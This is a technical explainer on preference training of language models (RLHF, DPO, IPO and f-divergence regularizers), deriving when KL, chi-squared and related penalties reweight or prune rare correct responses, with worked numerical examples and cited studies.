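# Pruning versus reweighting in preference optimization, and the loss of rare correct behaviors

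## How preference training changes the probability of each response

A language model gives a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. It writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Preference training usually comes next. People, or a model used in their place, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of response more likely. The older family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler procedure with the same goal.

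The probabilities of all the responses to a prompt add up to one, so when some responses become more likely, others become less likely. Many of those that lose probability are wrong, rude or useless, and training is meant to remove them, but some are correct and merely uncommon. Whether an uncommon correct response becomes less likely or disappears depends mostly on the training objective.

The *policy*, π, is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model before preference training. The *score*, r(x, y), is a numerical estimate of how good y is as a response to x, and it can be wrong.

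### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons only record which of two responses won. The usual way to get scores out of them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

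A score gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 0.85 means the higher-scoring response wins about 70% of the time. In RLHF, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

Each response has one score, which is the same for all raters. If raters choose A over B 70% of the time, the fitted gap between their scores is about 0.85, whether each rater leans slightly towards A or two camps disagree completely.

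### The objective and its solution

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

(average score of responses drawn from π) − β · D(π, π_ref)

where D measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and β sets how much that movement costs. The second term is the *regularizer*. It is there because scores are imperfect, and a policy free to chase them anywhere tends to get worse in other ways. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, reports that lowering β let the model drift further and that more drift typically meant lower average results across its benchmarks.

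The standard choice for D is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the policy of log(π/π_ref). With it, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) rescales the products so that they add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the score as new evidence.

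The formula is easiest to understand through the ratio of two responses, because Z(x) cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work through what follows. If two responses have equal scores, their ratio stays exactly what it was in the reference model, whatever β is. A correct answer that was fifteen times rarer than another correct answer remains fifteen times rarer. If the scores differ, the gap divided by β goes into an exponential. For two responses that were equally likely at the start, a score gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, makes the better one 2.6 × 10^43 times likelier. At β = 0.15, the top of the range that *Tulu 3* tried in its smaller runs, the same gap roughly doubles the ratio. (Projects put scores on different scales, so a value of β means little until one knows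 the typical score gap.)

In the earlier example of a 70/30 split, if A and B are equally likely in the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A 70% and B 30%, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B becomes (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

Papers draw seemingly opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that KL regularization prevents "mode collapse", the concentration of a model on a few outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings produce mode collapse by design. The two results are mathematically compatible because the proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. A response can still be 10^43 times less likely than another, and so practically never be sampled.

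### DPO in three lines

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. The derivation, which Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, restate compactly, begins by solving the formula above for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a score for every response. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Both answer the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimize on a dataset of pairs:

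loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It can decrease when the preferred response becomes more likely, when the rejected one becomes less likely, or when both become less likely but the rejected one's log-probability drops more. Researchers call this last case likelihood displacement.

### Divergences, pruning and reweighting

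KL divergence belongs to a larger family called *f-divergences*. For a function f, usually convex, with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average of f(u) over responses drawn from the reference model, where u = π/π_ref. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to a range of these penalties. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence in the objective above, known as *reverse KL*, which equals the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives *forward KL*, which is the average of log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. Choosing f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

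Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering" because a distribution fitted by reverse KL may concentrate on one peak of its target, while one fitted by forward KL must put some probability wherever the target has any. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this description holds when the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target, but is a poor guide to choosing a regularizer for a language model. In that setting, the regularization strength β, the score gaps and the reference probabilities largely determine how many good responses keep substantial probability.

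The *support* of a distribution is the set of responses with probability above zero. A standard language model has full support because it gives every token nonzero probability at each step. *Reweighting* changes a response's probability but leaves it in the support, while *pruning* sets its probability to zero. Whether an objective calls for reweighting or pruning depends on how steeply f falls near u = 0. The KL optimum always reweights, whereas the chi-squared optimum can prune, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

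*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy case in which a prompt has five possible responses. The first three are correct and score 1, and the other two are wrong and score 0. The pruned column shows the reference model restricted to correct responses, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The reweighted columns apply the KL formula.

| Response | Score | Reference | Reweighted, β = 0.5 | Reweighted, β = 0.1 | Pruned |
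|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.388 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.317 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.00002 | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the two methods give almost the same result, and either is acceptable if the scores are right. Suppose, however, that response 1 is correct but gets a 0 by mistake. Reweighting lowers its probability from 10% to 2.8% at β = 0.5, and to about 1 in 88,000 at β = 0.1. Pruning lowers it to zero. If the pruned model becomes the reference for another round of training, the probability stays at zero even if the score is corrected, because the KL formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor based on the score. After reweighting, a corrected score could still raise the probability, even from 1 in 88,000.

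### Verifiers and pass@k

In some domains, a program called a *verifier* can score responses. It compares a final answer with the known one, runs code against unit tests, or checks a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, which typically gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Many versions keep the KL penalty, but some drop it. In the *Tulu 3* experiments on grade-school mathematics, using the verifier's score alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it.

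*Pass@k*, the measure used with verifiers, is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by sampling n = 200 programs per problem, counting the number c that passed the tests, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-program subsets that contain no correct program. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one of their example problems, each sample had a 0.005 probability of success, so a hundred samples would include a correct one about 39% of the time. Training can move pass@1 and pass@k at large k in opposite directions. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k measures *coverage*, meaning whether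 the model can produce a correct response within a realistic number of attempts.

### Why a correct response can be rare

A *rare correct behavior* is a response that is right, or at least legitimate, and has low probability under the reference model. Such responses can have low probability for quite different reasons.

The response may use an unusual method. Most mathematics problems can be solved by several valid methods. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, had a language model list distinct solution methods for 1,000 problems, and it listed at least four for every problem. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every correct method the same score, so under the KL solution the unusual method keeps the same probability relative to the usual one.

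If a response expresses a minority opinion, its score is likely to be lower because most raters disagree with it. The exponential in the formula then widens the gap.

A cautiously worded response can also lose a comparison, even when it is the most accurate one the model could write given what it has learned. For example, raters may prefer "1912" to "I am not sure, but probably 1912", depending on who they are and what instructions they were given.

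The response may also be original in style, such as a story with an odd structure. Original text is improbable almost by definition, and raters may love it or hate it.

### Where a response can vanish

A missing response may have dropped out at any of three points, and the remedies differ.

A rare correct response may be missing from the *optimum* of the objective. In that case, even flawless training would lose it, and only a different objective, different scores or a different β would help. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the average-score term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Dymetman adds that when scores only mark responses as right or wrong, a policy that always repeats one correct answer earns the same average score as a policy that spreads its probability over all correct answers.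 The KL penalty breaks this tie in favor of keeping the reference model's proportions.

A rare correct response may vanish during training even though the optimum would keep it. Real training adjusts shared parameters using finite samples and may never reach the optimum. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-response example. One is correct 93% of the time and nearly preserves the 20/44/36 proportions among the correct responses. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on response 3. At small β, the second policy scores higher on the objective because five extra percentage points of correctness outweigh the lost variety. An optimizer that cannot reach the ideal distribution may therefore settle on a narrow one.

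Finally, a rare correct response may be lost at *sampling*. Chen and colleagues sampled their programs with top-p set to 0.95, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. A response that needs even one discarded token cannot appear, whatever probability the trained policy gives it, so a decoding setting can prune a response that the objective only reweighted. The best temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, was 0.2 for one of their models when only one sample counted and 0.8 when a hundred did. Losses at sampling are easy to undo, unlike losses in the trained weights. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, switched off step-by-step reasoning in trained models from the open Olmo 3 family to test whether the generation format was limiting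 variety. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, and the variety of final answers did not recover.

### Why the cleanest evidence comes from checkable tasks

A fall in variety does not by itself show that training has narrowed the range of correct answers, because removing varied wrong answers also reduces variety, and that is an improvement. A verifier makes it possible to separate the two effects. On six checkable tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety over all sixteen sampled responses to a prompt, and then over the correct ones only. A drop in the second measure means that the correct answers have become less varied. Verifiers can be wrong, since Chen and colleagues' programming problems had an average of 7.7 tests each, and an incorrect program can pass that many. But a verifier's standard for correctness is explicit, and anyone can rerun the check.

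Opinions and stories have no such standard, so Karouzos and colleagues had to use another language model to judge quality on open-ended tasks. That model's preferences may resemble those that narrowed the outputs. On contested topics, one group of their models kept producing answers that contradicted each other even as the phrasing converged. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real plurality of views or incoherence.

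## Which regularizers set a response's probability to exactly zero

The KL penalty only reweights responses, while some other f-divergences can prune them. Whether a divergence can prune depends on the slope of f at u = 0, where u = π/π_ref.

### Deriving the cutoff

For a single prompt, the problem is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y))

over policies whose probabilities add up to one and are never negative. Take f to be convex. Moving a little probability onto response y raises the average score by r(y) per unit moved, and raises the penalty by β f′(u(y)) per unit, where f′ is the slope of f. The net gain is r(y) − β f′(u(y)). At the optimum, this net gain has to be the same for all responses that have any probability, because otherwise a shift from a response with a low gain to one with a high gain would improve the objective. Call the common value λ. Then

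u(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ takes a slope and returns the u at which f has that slope.

The non-negativity constraint matters when no positive u solves this equation. A response stays at zero if even the first sliver of probability would gain no more than λ, which happens when

r(y) ≤ λ + β f′(0)

Here f′(0) is the limit of f′(u) as u falls to zero. If that limit is minus infinity, no finite score satisfies the inequality, so the optimum gives every response a positive probability. If the limit is finite, the optimum gives zero probability to every response that scores at or below a cutoff. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove this for strictly convex f and a reference model with full support, and show that the optimum is unique.

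A finite slope allows pruning but doesn't guarantee it, because a large enough β pushes the cutoff below the lowest score. The requirement that the probabilities add up to one determines λ. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises λ by the same constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the cutoff is always relative to the other responses to the same prompt. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) bases much of its analysis on this invariance.

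### The common regularizers compared

The table applies the test to seven penalties. Most of the functions come from Wang and colleagues, and the mixed penalty comes from Huang and colleagues.

| Regularizer | f(u) | f′(0) | What happens to u as the score falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | −∞ | Shrinks exponentially |
| Forward KL | −log u | −∞ | Shrinks as β/(λ − r) |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | −∞ | Shrinks exponentially |
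| Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | −∞ | Shrinks as (β/(β + λ − r))² |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | −1 | Falls in a straight line and stops at zero |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −½ | Drops to zero in one step |
| Mixed chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² + u log u | −∞ | Shrinks exponentially |

The chi-squared row uses ½(u − 1)², as Huang and colleagues do. Some papers leave out the factor of ½, and then the same optimum occurs at half the β.

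Total variation is the crudest of the seven regularizers. Moving a unit of probability from a low-scored response to the top-scored one adds β to the penalty, half for each response. The move improves the objective whenever the gap between their scores exceeds β. Every response scoring more than β below the best therefore ends up with probability zero, the best response gains the probability they lose, and the rest keep their reference probabilities.

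Several rows belong to the family of *power divergences*, which have a parameter α and whose optimum is given by Latham and Moharrami. At α = ½ the divergence is Hellinger up to a constant factor, as α approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL, and at α = 2 it is chi-squared. The slope at zero is −1/(α − 1), which is finite, for α above 1, and minus infinity for α of 1 or less. Reverse KL therefore keeps every response, but any α above 1 can prune. The change is gradual in practice. At α = 1.1 the slope at zero is −10, so a response has to fall far below λ before it is pruned.

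### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A and B are common and good. C is correct but rare, and the reward model scores it far too low. D is wrong.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 60% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | 73.5% | 24.6% | 0.49% | 1.33% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.5 | 72.0% | 24.3% | 0.82% | 2.82% |
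| Mixed chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 68.3% | 28.1% | 0.91% | 2.7% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.001% | 0.0006% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 87.8% | 11.2% | 0.23% | 0.75% |
| Mixed chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chi-squared rows are easy to check by hand. At β = 0.5, suppose that only A and B have nonzero probability. Their probabilities add up to one when λ = 0.878, which puts the cutoff at 0.878 − 0.5 = 0.378. C and D score below that, so both get zero probability, as assumed. As β shrinks, D drops out at β = 0.84, C at 0.66 and B at 0.12. B drops out because A scores slightly higher, even though B is a good answer with an accurate score.

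At β = 0.1, forward KL appears to preserve C better than the other penalties do, but it preserves D just as well. Its optimum reduces the probabilities of low-scored responses so little that they roughly keep their reference proportions, and D was four times as likely as C under the reference. Switching to forward KL to save rare correct answers is therefore likely to save wrong ones too.

Comparing the rows at equal β would also be a mistake, because the same β imposes different amounts of pressure under different penalties, and even under the same penalty written two ways. For example, without the half in the chi-squared formula, C keeps a probability of 0.7% at β = 0.5 instead of falling to zero. It is fairer to adjust β until the policies reach the same average score, then compare them.

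| Average score | Regularizer | β | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.933 | Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.49% | 1.33% |
| 0.933 | Forward KL | 0.31 | 0.59% | 1.99% |
| 0.933 | Chi-squared | 0.9 | 0.57% | 0.50% |
| 0.987 | Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.0006% |
| 0.987 | Forward KL | 0.034 | 0.083% | 0.27% |
| 0.987 | Chi-squared | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

At the lower average score, the choice of penalty makes little difference to C's probability, and chi-squared prunes nothing. It leaves C with slightly more probability than reverse KL does, and D with less. The penalties' effects on C differ greatly only when training pushes hard for a high score. Forward KL then leaves C with about 80 times as much probability as reverse KL does, and chi-squared leaves it with none. Four made-up responses cannot show how large these effects are in a real model, but they suggest that knowing both the divergence and how hard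 the developers optimized is more informative than knowing the divergence alone.

### Sparsemax and Tsallis entropy

Exact zeros appeared earlier in reinforcement learning for robots and other agents that choose from a list of actions. The usual regularizer there is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability and uses no reference model. With the standard Shannon entropy, the optimal policy is a *softmax*, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by the bonus's coefficient. Every action therefore keeps a nonzero probability, even a very bad one.

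Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, replaced Shannon entropy with a Tsallis entropy equal to half the difference between one and the sum of the squared probabilities. Each action's probability under the optimal policy is then its scaled value minus a threshold, or zero if that is negative. This operation, called *sparsemax*, finds the probability distribution closest in straight-line distance to the vector of scaled values. For the four scores above and a coefficient of 1, softmax gives 38%, 31%, 17% and 14%, while sparsemax gives 60%, 40%, 0% and 0%.

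The sparse bonus is the chi-squared penalty with a reference model that treats all actions as equally likely, up to a rescaling of the coefficient, so sparsemax and the chi-squared cutoff produce zeros by the same mechanism. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) traces sparse attention, in which a network completely ignores most of its input, to the same cutoff in Tsallis's generalized exponential.

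In *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) proved that, for a broad class of bonuses, the optimal policy gives zero probability to every action whose value lies below a threshold. The threshold depends on a slope at zero, as in the derivation above. When the slope is infinite, as with Shannon entropy, the threshold is minus infinity and no action gets zero probability. Tsallis entropy is one of many bonuses that prune, and Li and colleagues built others from exponential and trigonometric functions.

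They also proved that the coefficient controls the number of zeros. Assuming a finite slope, the policy keeps a single action in each situation as the coefficient goes to zero. As the coefficient grows without limit, all actions return and their probabilities become equal. With a reference model in place of the equal distribution, a very large β returns the policy to the reference probabilities.

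They also show that if one bonus can prune and a second cannot, adding any positive amount of the second to the first gives a bonus that cannot prune. This is because the second bonus has an infinite slope, which stays infinite when added to the first bonus's finite slope.

### Why the standard DPO derivation rules out pruning

The DPO loss depends on recovering scores from the policy. For a general f, rearranging the condition for the optimum gives

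r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ

and λ cancels between two responses, as the Z(x) term does under KL. The rearrangement holds only for responses with positive probability. For a pruned response, the optimum reveals only that its score was at or below the cutoff.

In the example at β = 0.5, chi-squared gives both C and D a ratio of zero. Their scores are 0.2 and 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters prefer C to D about 55% of the time. The policy loses this difference, so anyone who computed scores from it would conclude that the two are equally good. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that zero lie outside the domain of f′, which excludes chi-squared and total variation from their extension of DPO.

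Pipano and colleagues considered any continuous f whose slope is continuous for positive u and has a limit, finite or infinite, as u falls to zero. They showed that the DPO derivation works for such an f if and only if that limit is minus infinity. Their proof uses the fact that the derivation works exactly when every optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. The result does not require f to be convex, so they could use penalties that earlier work had excluded, such as ½(log u)², the basis of their SquaredPO loss.

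The standard derivation of DPO therefore excludes every regularizer that can prune. This result applies to optimal policies and doesn't establish how far actual DPO training pushes a response's probability towards zero. One can still optimize a pruning objective by training a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning against it, an approach that Huang and colleagues analyze for chi-squared regularization. Even then, a standard language model could only approach the optimum, because it gives every response a nonzero probability.

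*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes the same problem in the older setting. With Shannon entropy, any policy that satisfies a single equation linking action probabilities to rewards is optimal. With the sparse Tsallis bonus, the equation needs extra terms for actions with zero probability, and a policy that satisfies it is guaranteed only to be close to optimal.

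Huang and colleagues wanted a DPO-style loss that included the chi-squared penalty, so they added the KL penalty to it and obtained the mixed chi-squared divergence in the table. Its slope is u + log u. For large u, the penalty behaves like chi-squared. Near zero, the logarithm dominates and the slope goes to minus infinity, so every response keeps a nonzero probability. They call this the barrier property. The resulting loss, χPO, differs from DPO by one extra term.

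The KL part keeps probabilities above zero, but they can still be extremely small. Huang and colleagues prove that their statistical guarantees are the same for any positive weight on the KL part up to one. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, giving the KL part a tenth of its full weight leaves C with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. The DPO derivation works again, but C will never be sampled in practice. Even at full weight, the lowest ratio possible under the mixed penalty has the same exponential form as under plain KL.

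### The cutoff depends on the score

The inequality r ≤ λ + β f′(0) has no term for the response's own reference probability, so all responses to a prompt face the same cutoff, however rare they are. If the reward model had given C its proper score of 1.0, chi-squared at β = 0.5 would have raised C from 2% to 2.4%, multiplying it by the same factor as A. Any score above about 0.38 would have kept C's probability above zero. A pruning regularizer removes a rare correct response only when its score is too low relative to the alternatives.

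The rarer a response is, the less it influences λ. Suppose C had the same bad score of 0.2 but a reference probability of 47%, with A at 30%, B at 15% and D still at 8%. C's larger share would pull λ down, and the cutoff at β = 0.5 would fall from 0.38 to about 0.02, so C would survive with 17%. A common response with an unfair score can thus lower the cutoff enough to partly offset that score, while a rare one has little effect on the cutoff, which the common responses determine.

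Rarity matters more if rare responses also get less accurate scores, and they probably do. A low-probability response rarely appears in the comparisons used to train a reward model, so the model has to extrapolate its score. Huang and colleagues give an example with n comparisons and two responses that each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither response appears in the data. Latham and Moharrami note, about their own assumptions, that a reference model can give every response positive probability and still provide poor statistical coverage.

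There is less direct evidence. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) examined reward models that pick the best of many sampled answers. As the number of samples grew, they more often included a correct answer, but the reward model increasingly failed to pick it. For most questions, the highest-scoring incorrect answers occurred fewer than five times among the samples. The paper takes this as a sign that reward models generalize badly to infrequent responses.

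That is some support for the worry, but it shows rare wrong answers scored too high, whereas pruning harms rare correct answers scored too low. The pattern could also arise if scores were equally noisy for all answers, because wrong answers tend to be scattered over many rare values, so the score most inflated by noise would usually belong to a rare one. A better test would take correct solutions of equal quality, sort them by their probability under the reference model, and check whether the rarer ones receive lower scores or only more variable ones. Variable scores would be enough to cause losses under a cutoff, since a correct response whose score falls below the cutoff by chance gets probability zero, and an overly high score for another response does not restore it.

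Scoring errors on very rare responses may also matter little for the trained model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studied policy-gradient training, the type of reinforcement learning normally used in RLHF, and proved that wrong scores on responses with low initial probability have a negligible effect on the outcome. This is expected when training relies on samples, because such responses rarely come up. The proof also covers the idealized case in which every response contributes to every update. Even then, a response's influence scales with its current probability, so a rare response stays rare for the period of training the proof covers. The low score therefore harms C less than the formula for the optimum predicts, but a correct score would not have rescued C either.

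### The case for pruning

Many responses should have a probability of zero. Li and colleagues describe pruning as a filter that discards bad actions and keeps near-optimal ones, and their main example is an autonomous vehicle planning a route. A policy that always picks the single best route has no alternative if that route is congested. A softmax policy has alternatives but also gives some probability to terrible routes. A sparse policy can keep several good routes and drop the rest. Nachum and colleagues add that policies that leave some probability on bad actions may be unsafe to execute.

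The problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. Lee and colleagues bounded how much performance is lost under each bonus relative to the best possible policy. For a single decision with n actions, the bound is the bonus's coefficient times log n under Shannon entropy, and the coefficient times (n − 1)/(2n) under the sparse bonus. With a thousand actions, those factors are about 6.9 and 0.5, and only the first grows without limit. In experiments by Nachum and colleagues, the sparse version did better mainly on tasks with many actions.

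This argument applies only partly to language models. The bounds assume a bonus that pulls towards giving all actions equal probability, whereas a trained reference model already gives gibberish almost no probability. The argument still applies somewhat to long responses, because small risks per token add up. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a ruinous choice, a thousand-token response would avoid all such choices only 37% of the time.

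The other argument for chi-squared is that it limits the damage from scores that are too high. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model bounds how much a reward model's accuracy can fall when the policy changes what it samples. KL offers no comparable protection. They illustrate this with a small example, computed here for n = 100 and β = 0.1. One answer is safe and mediocre. Two others are rare, one excellent and one worthless, and the reward model swaps their scores because neither appeared in the comparisons.

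| Response | True score | Estimated score | Reference | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40.1% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| Excellent, rare | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0 | 0.04% |
| Worthless, rare | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Other worthless answers | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 0 | 3.7% |
| Average true score | | | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.483 | 0.467 |

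Under KL, the policy gives most of its probability to a worthless answer and ends up worse than the reference model. A larger β helps, but no β raises the KL policy's true average above about 0.42. Chi-squared nearly doubles the reference model's average, but it also sets the best answer's probability to zero.

Chi-squared regularization protects against inflated scores, but it also makes a rare excellent answer with an accurate score rise much more slowly than it would under KL. If scores span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, chi-squared can multiply a response's probability by at most 11, while KL can multiply it by up to about 22,000. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studied this tradeoff without any training, by sampling up to 1,024 answers from a model and selecting among them with an imperfect reward model. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, selection rules that used KL-style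 exponential weights or took the top score improved at first, then got worse because they selected answers with inflated scores. A rule based on chi-squared avoided the decline but stopped improving early. According to the paper's analysis, exponential weights work better when high-scoring answers are rare, and chi-squared weights when many answers score near the maximum, so its method adjusts the rule for each prompt.

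The chi-squared penalty reduces the harm from inflated scores because it grows quickly for large u. It produces exact zeros because its slope is finite at u = 0, a property that Huang and colleagues do not need for their guarantees. The mixed penalty keeps the quick growth but not the finite slope. In the table, it holds the worthless rare answer to 2.9% and gives the excellent one about fourteen times the probability that KL does.

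## How DPO and its variants push responses toward zero

The optimal policy behind the DPO loss gives every response a positive probability if all scores are finite. But DPO fits a policy to recorded comparisons rather than to scores, and datasets typically contain only one pair of responses per prompt. With so little data, the best-fitting score gap is infinite, so a positive probability is no longer guaranteed.

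### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response is certain to win only if the score gap is infinite. If the preferred response wins every recorded comparison, the best fit is an infinite gap. In the KL formula, the rejected response's probability relative to the preferred one contains the factor exp(−gap/β), which is zero for any β when the gap is infinite.

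The loss for a single pair behaves the same way. Let h be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one:

h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))

The DPO loss for this pair, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimizes it. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at h = 0, 0.31 at h = 10 and 0.007 at h = 50. A larger β makes the loss flatten sooner but doesn't give it a minimum. If each training step moves h in proportion to the gradient, h eventually grows roughly as (log t)/β after t steps, slowly but without limit.

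This can happen even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three independent comparisons will all favor it about half the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Suppose 45% of raters would choose an unusual correct answer over a more conventional response. If the pair is compared only once, the unusual answer loses 55% of the time, and training then pushes its probability toward zero just as it would for an answer that nobody likes.

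Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a policy over three responses, trained on one comparison of each pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every β they tried. They suggest that RLHF is less prone to the problem because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite scores that would fit the data best. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model.

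The argument assumes endless training and a policy that can set each response's probability independently. Developers stop training much earlier, and a language model's responses share parameters. The argument therefore shows that training pushes a rejected response's probability down, but not where that probability ends up.

### A finite target for the gap

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. This lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between two responses can't be infinite. The resulting loss for a pair is, up to a constant factor,

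(h − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), and pushing the rejected response further down raises it again. If the two responses start out equally likely and one is always preferred, the IPO optimum gives the rejected response a probability of 38% at β = 1, 27% at β = 0.5 and 0.7% at β = 0.1. Under DPO, its optimal probability is zero at all three values of β.

IPO makes β effective again, so developers can use it to choose how much of a rejected response's probability remains. A small β still removes the response for practical purposes. At β = 0.01, IPO's target is finite but leaves the rejected response with only about 2 × 10⁻²² of the probability.

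### Both probabilities can fall

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on h, which doesn't determine the probability of either response. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start at 10%, and all other responses share the remaining 80%. The two outcomes below have the same h, and so the same loss.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All unlabeled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
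| Outcome 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| Outcome 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |

In outcome 2, which is likelihood displacement, the preferred response has become a tenth as likely as it was, and almost all the probability has moved to responses that no rater compared.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement across a whole dataset as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the loss falls. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

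The loss also doesn't determine how much probability unlabeled responses get. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where raters have compared only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the IPO loss. If the first always wins, β = 1, and the starting policy gives the two equal probability, that ratio is 1.65 to 1. The third response can then have a probability of 0%, 12% or 97% without changing the loss.

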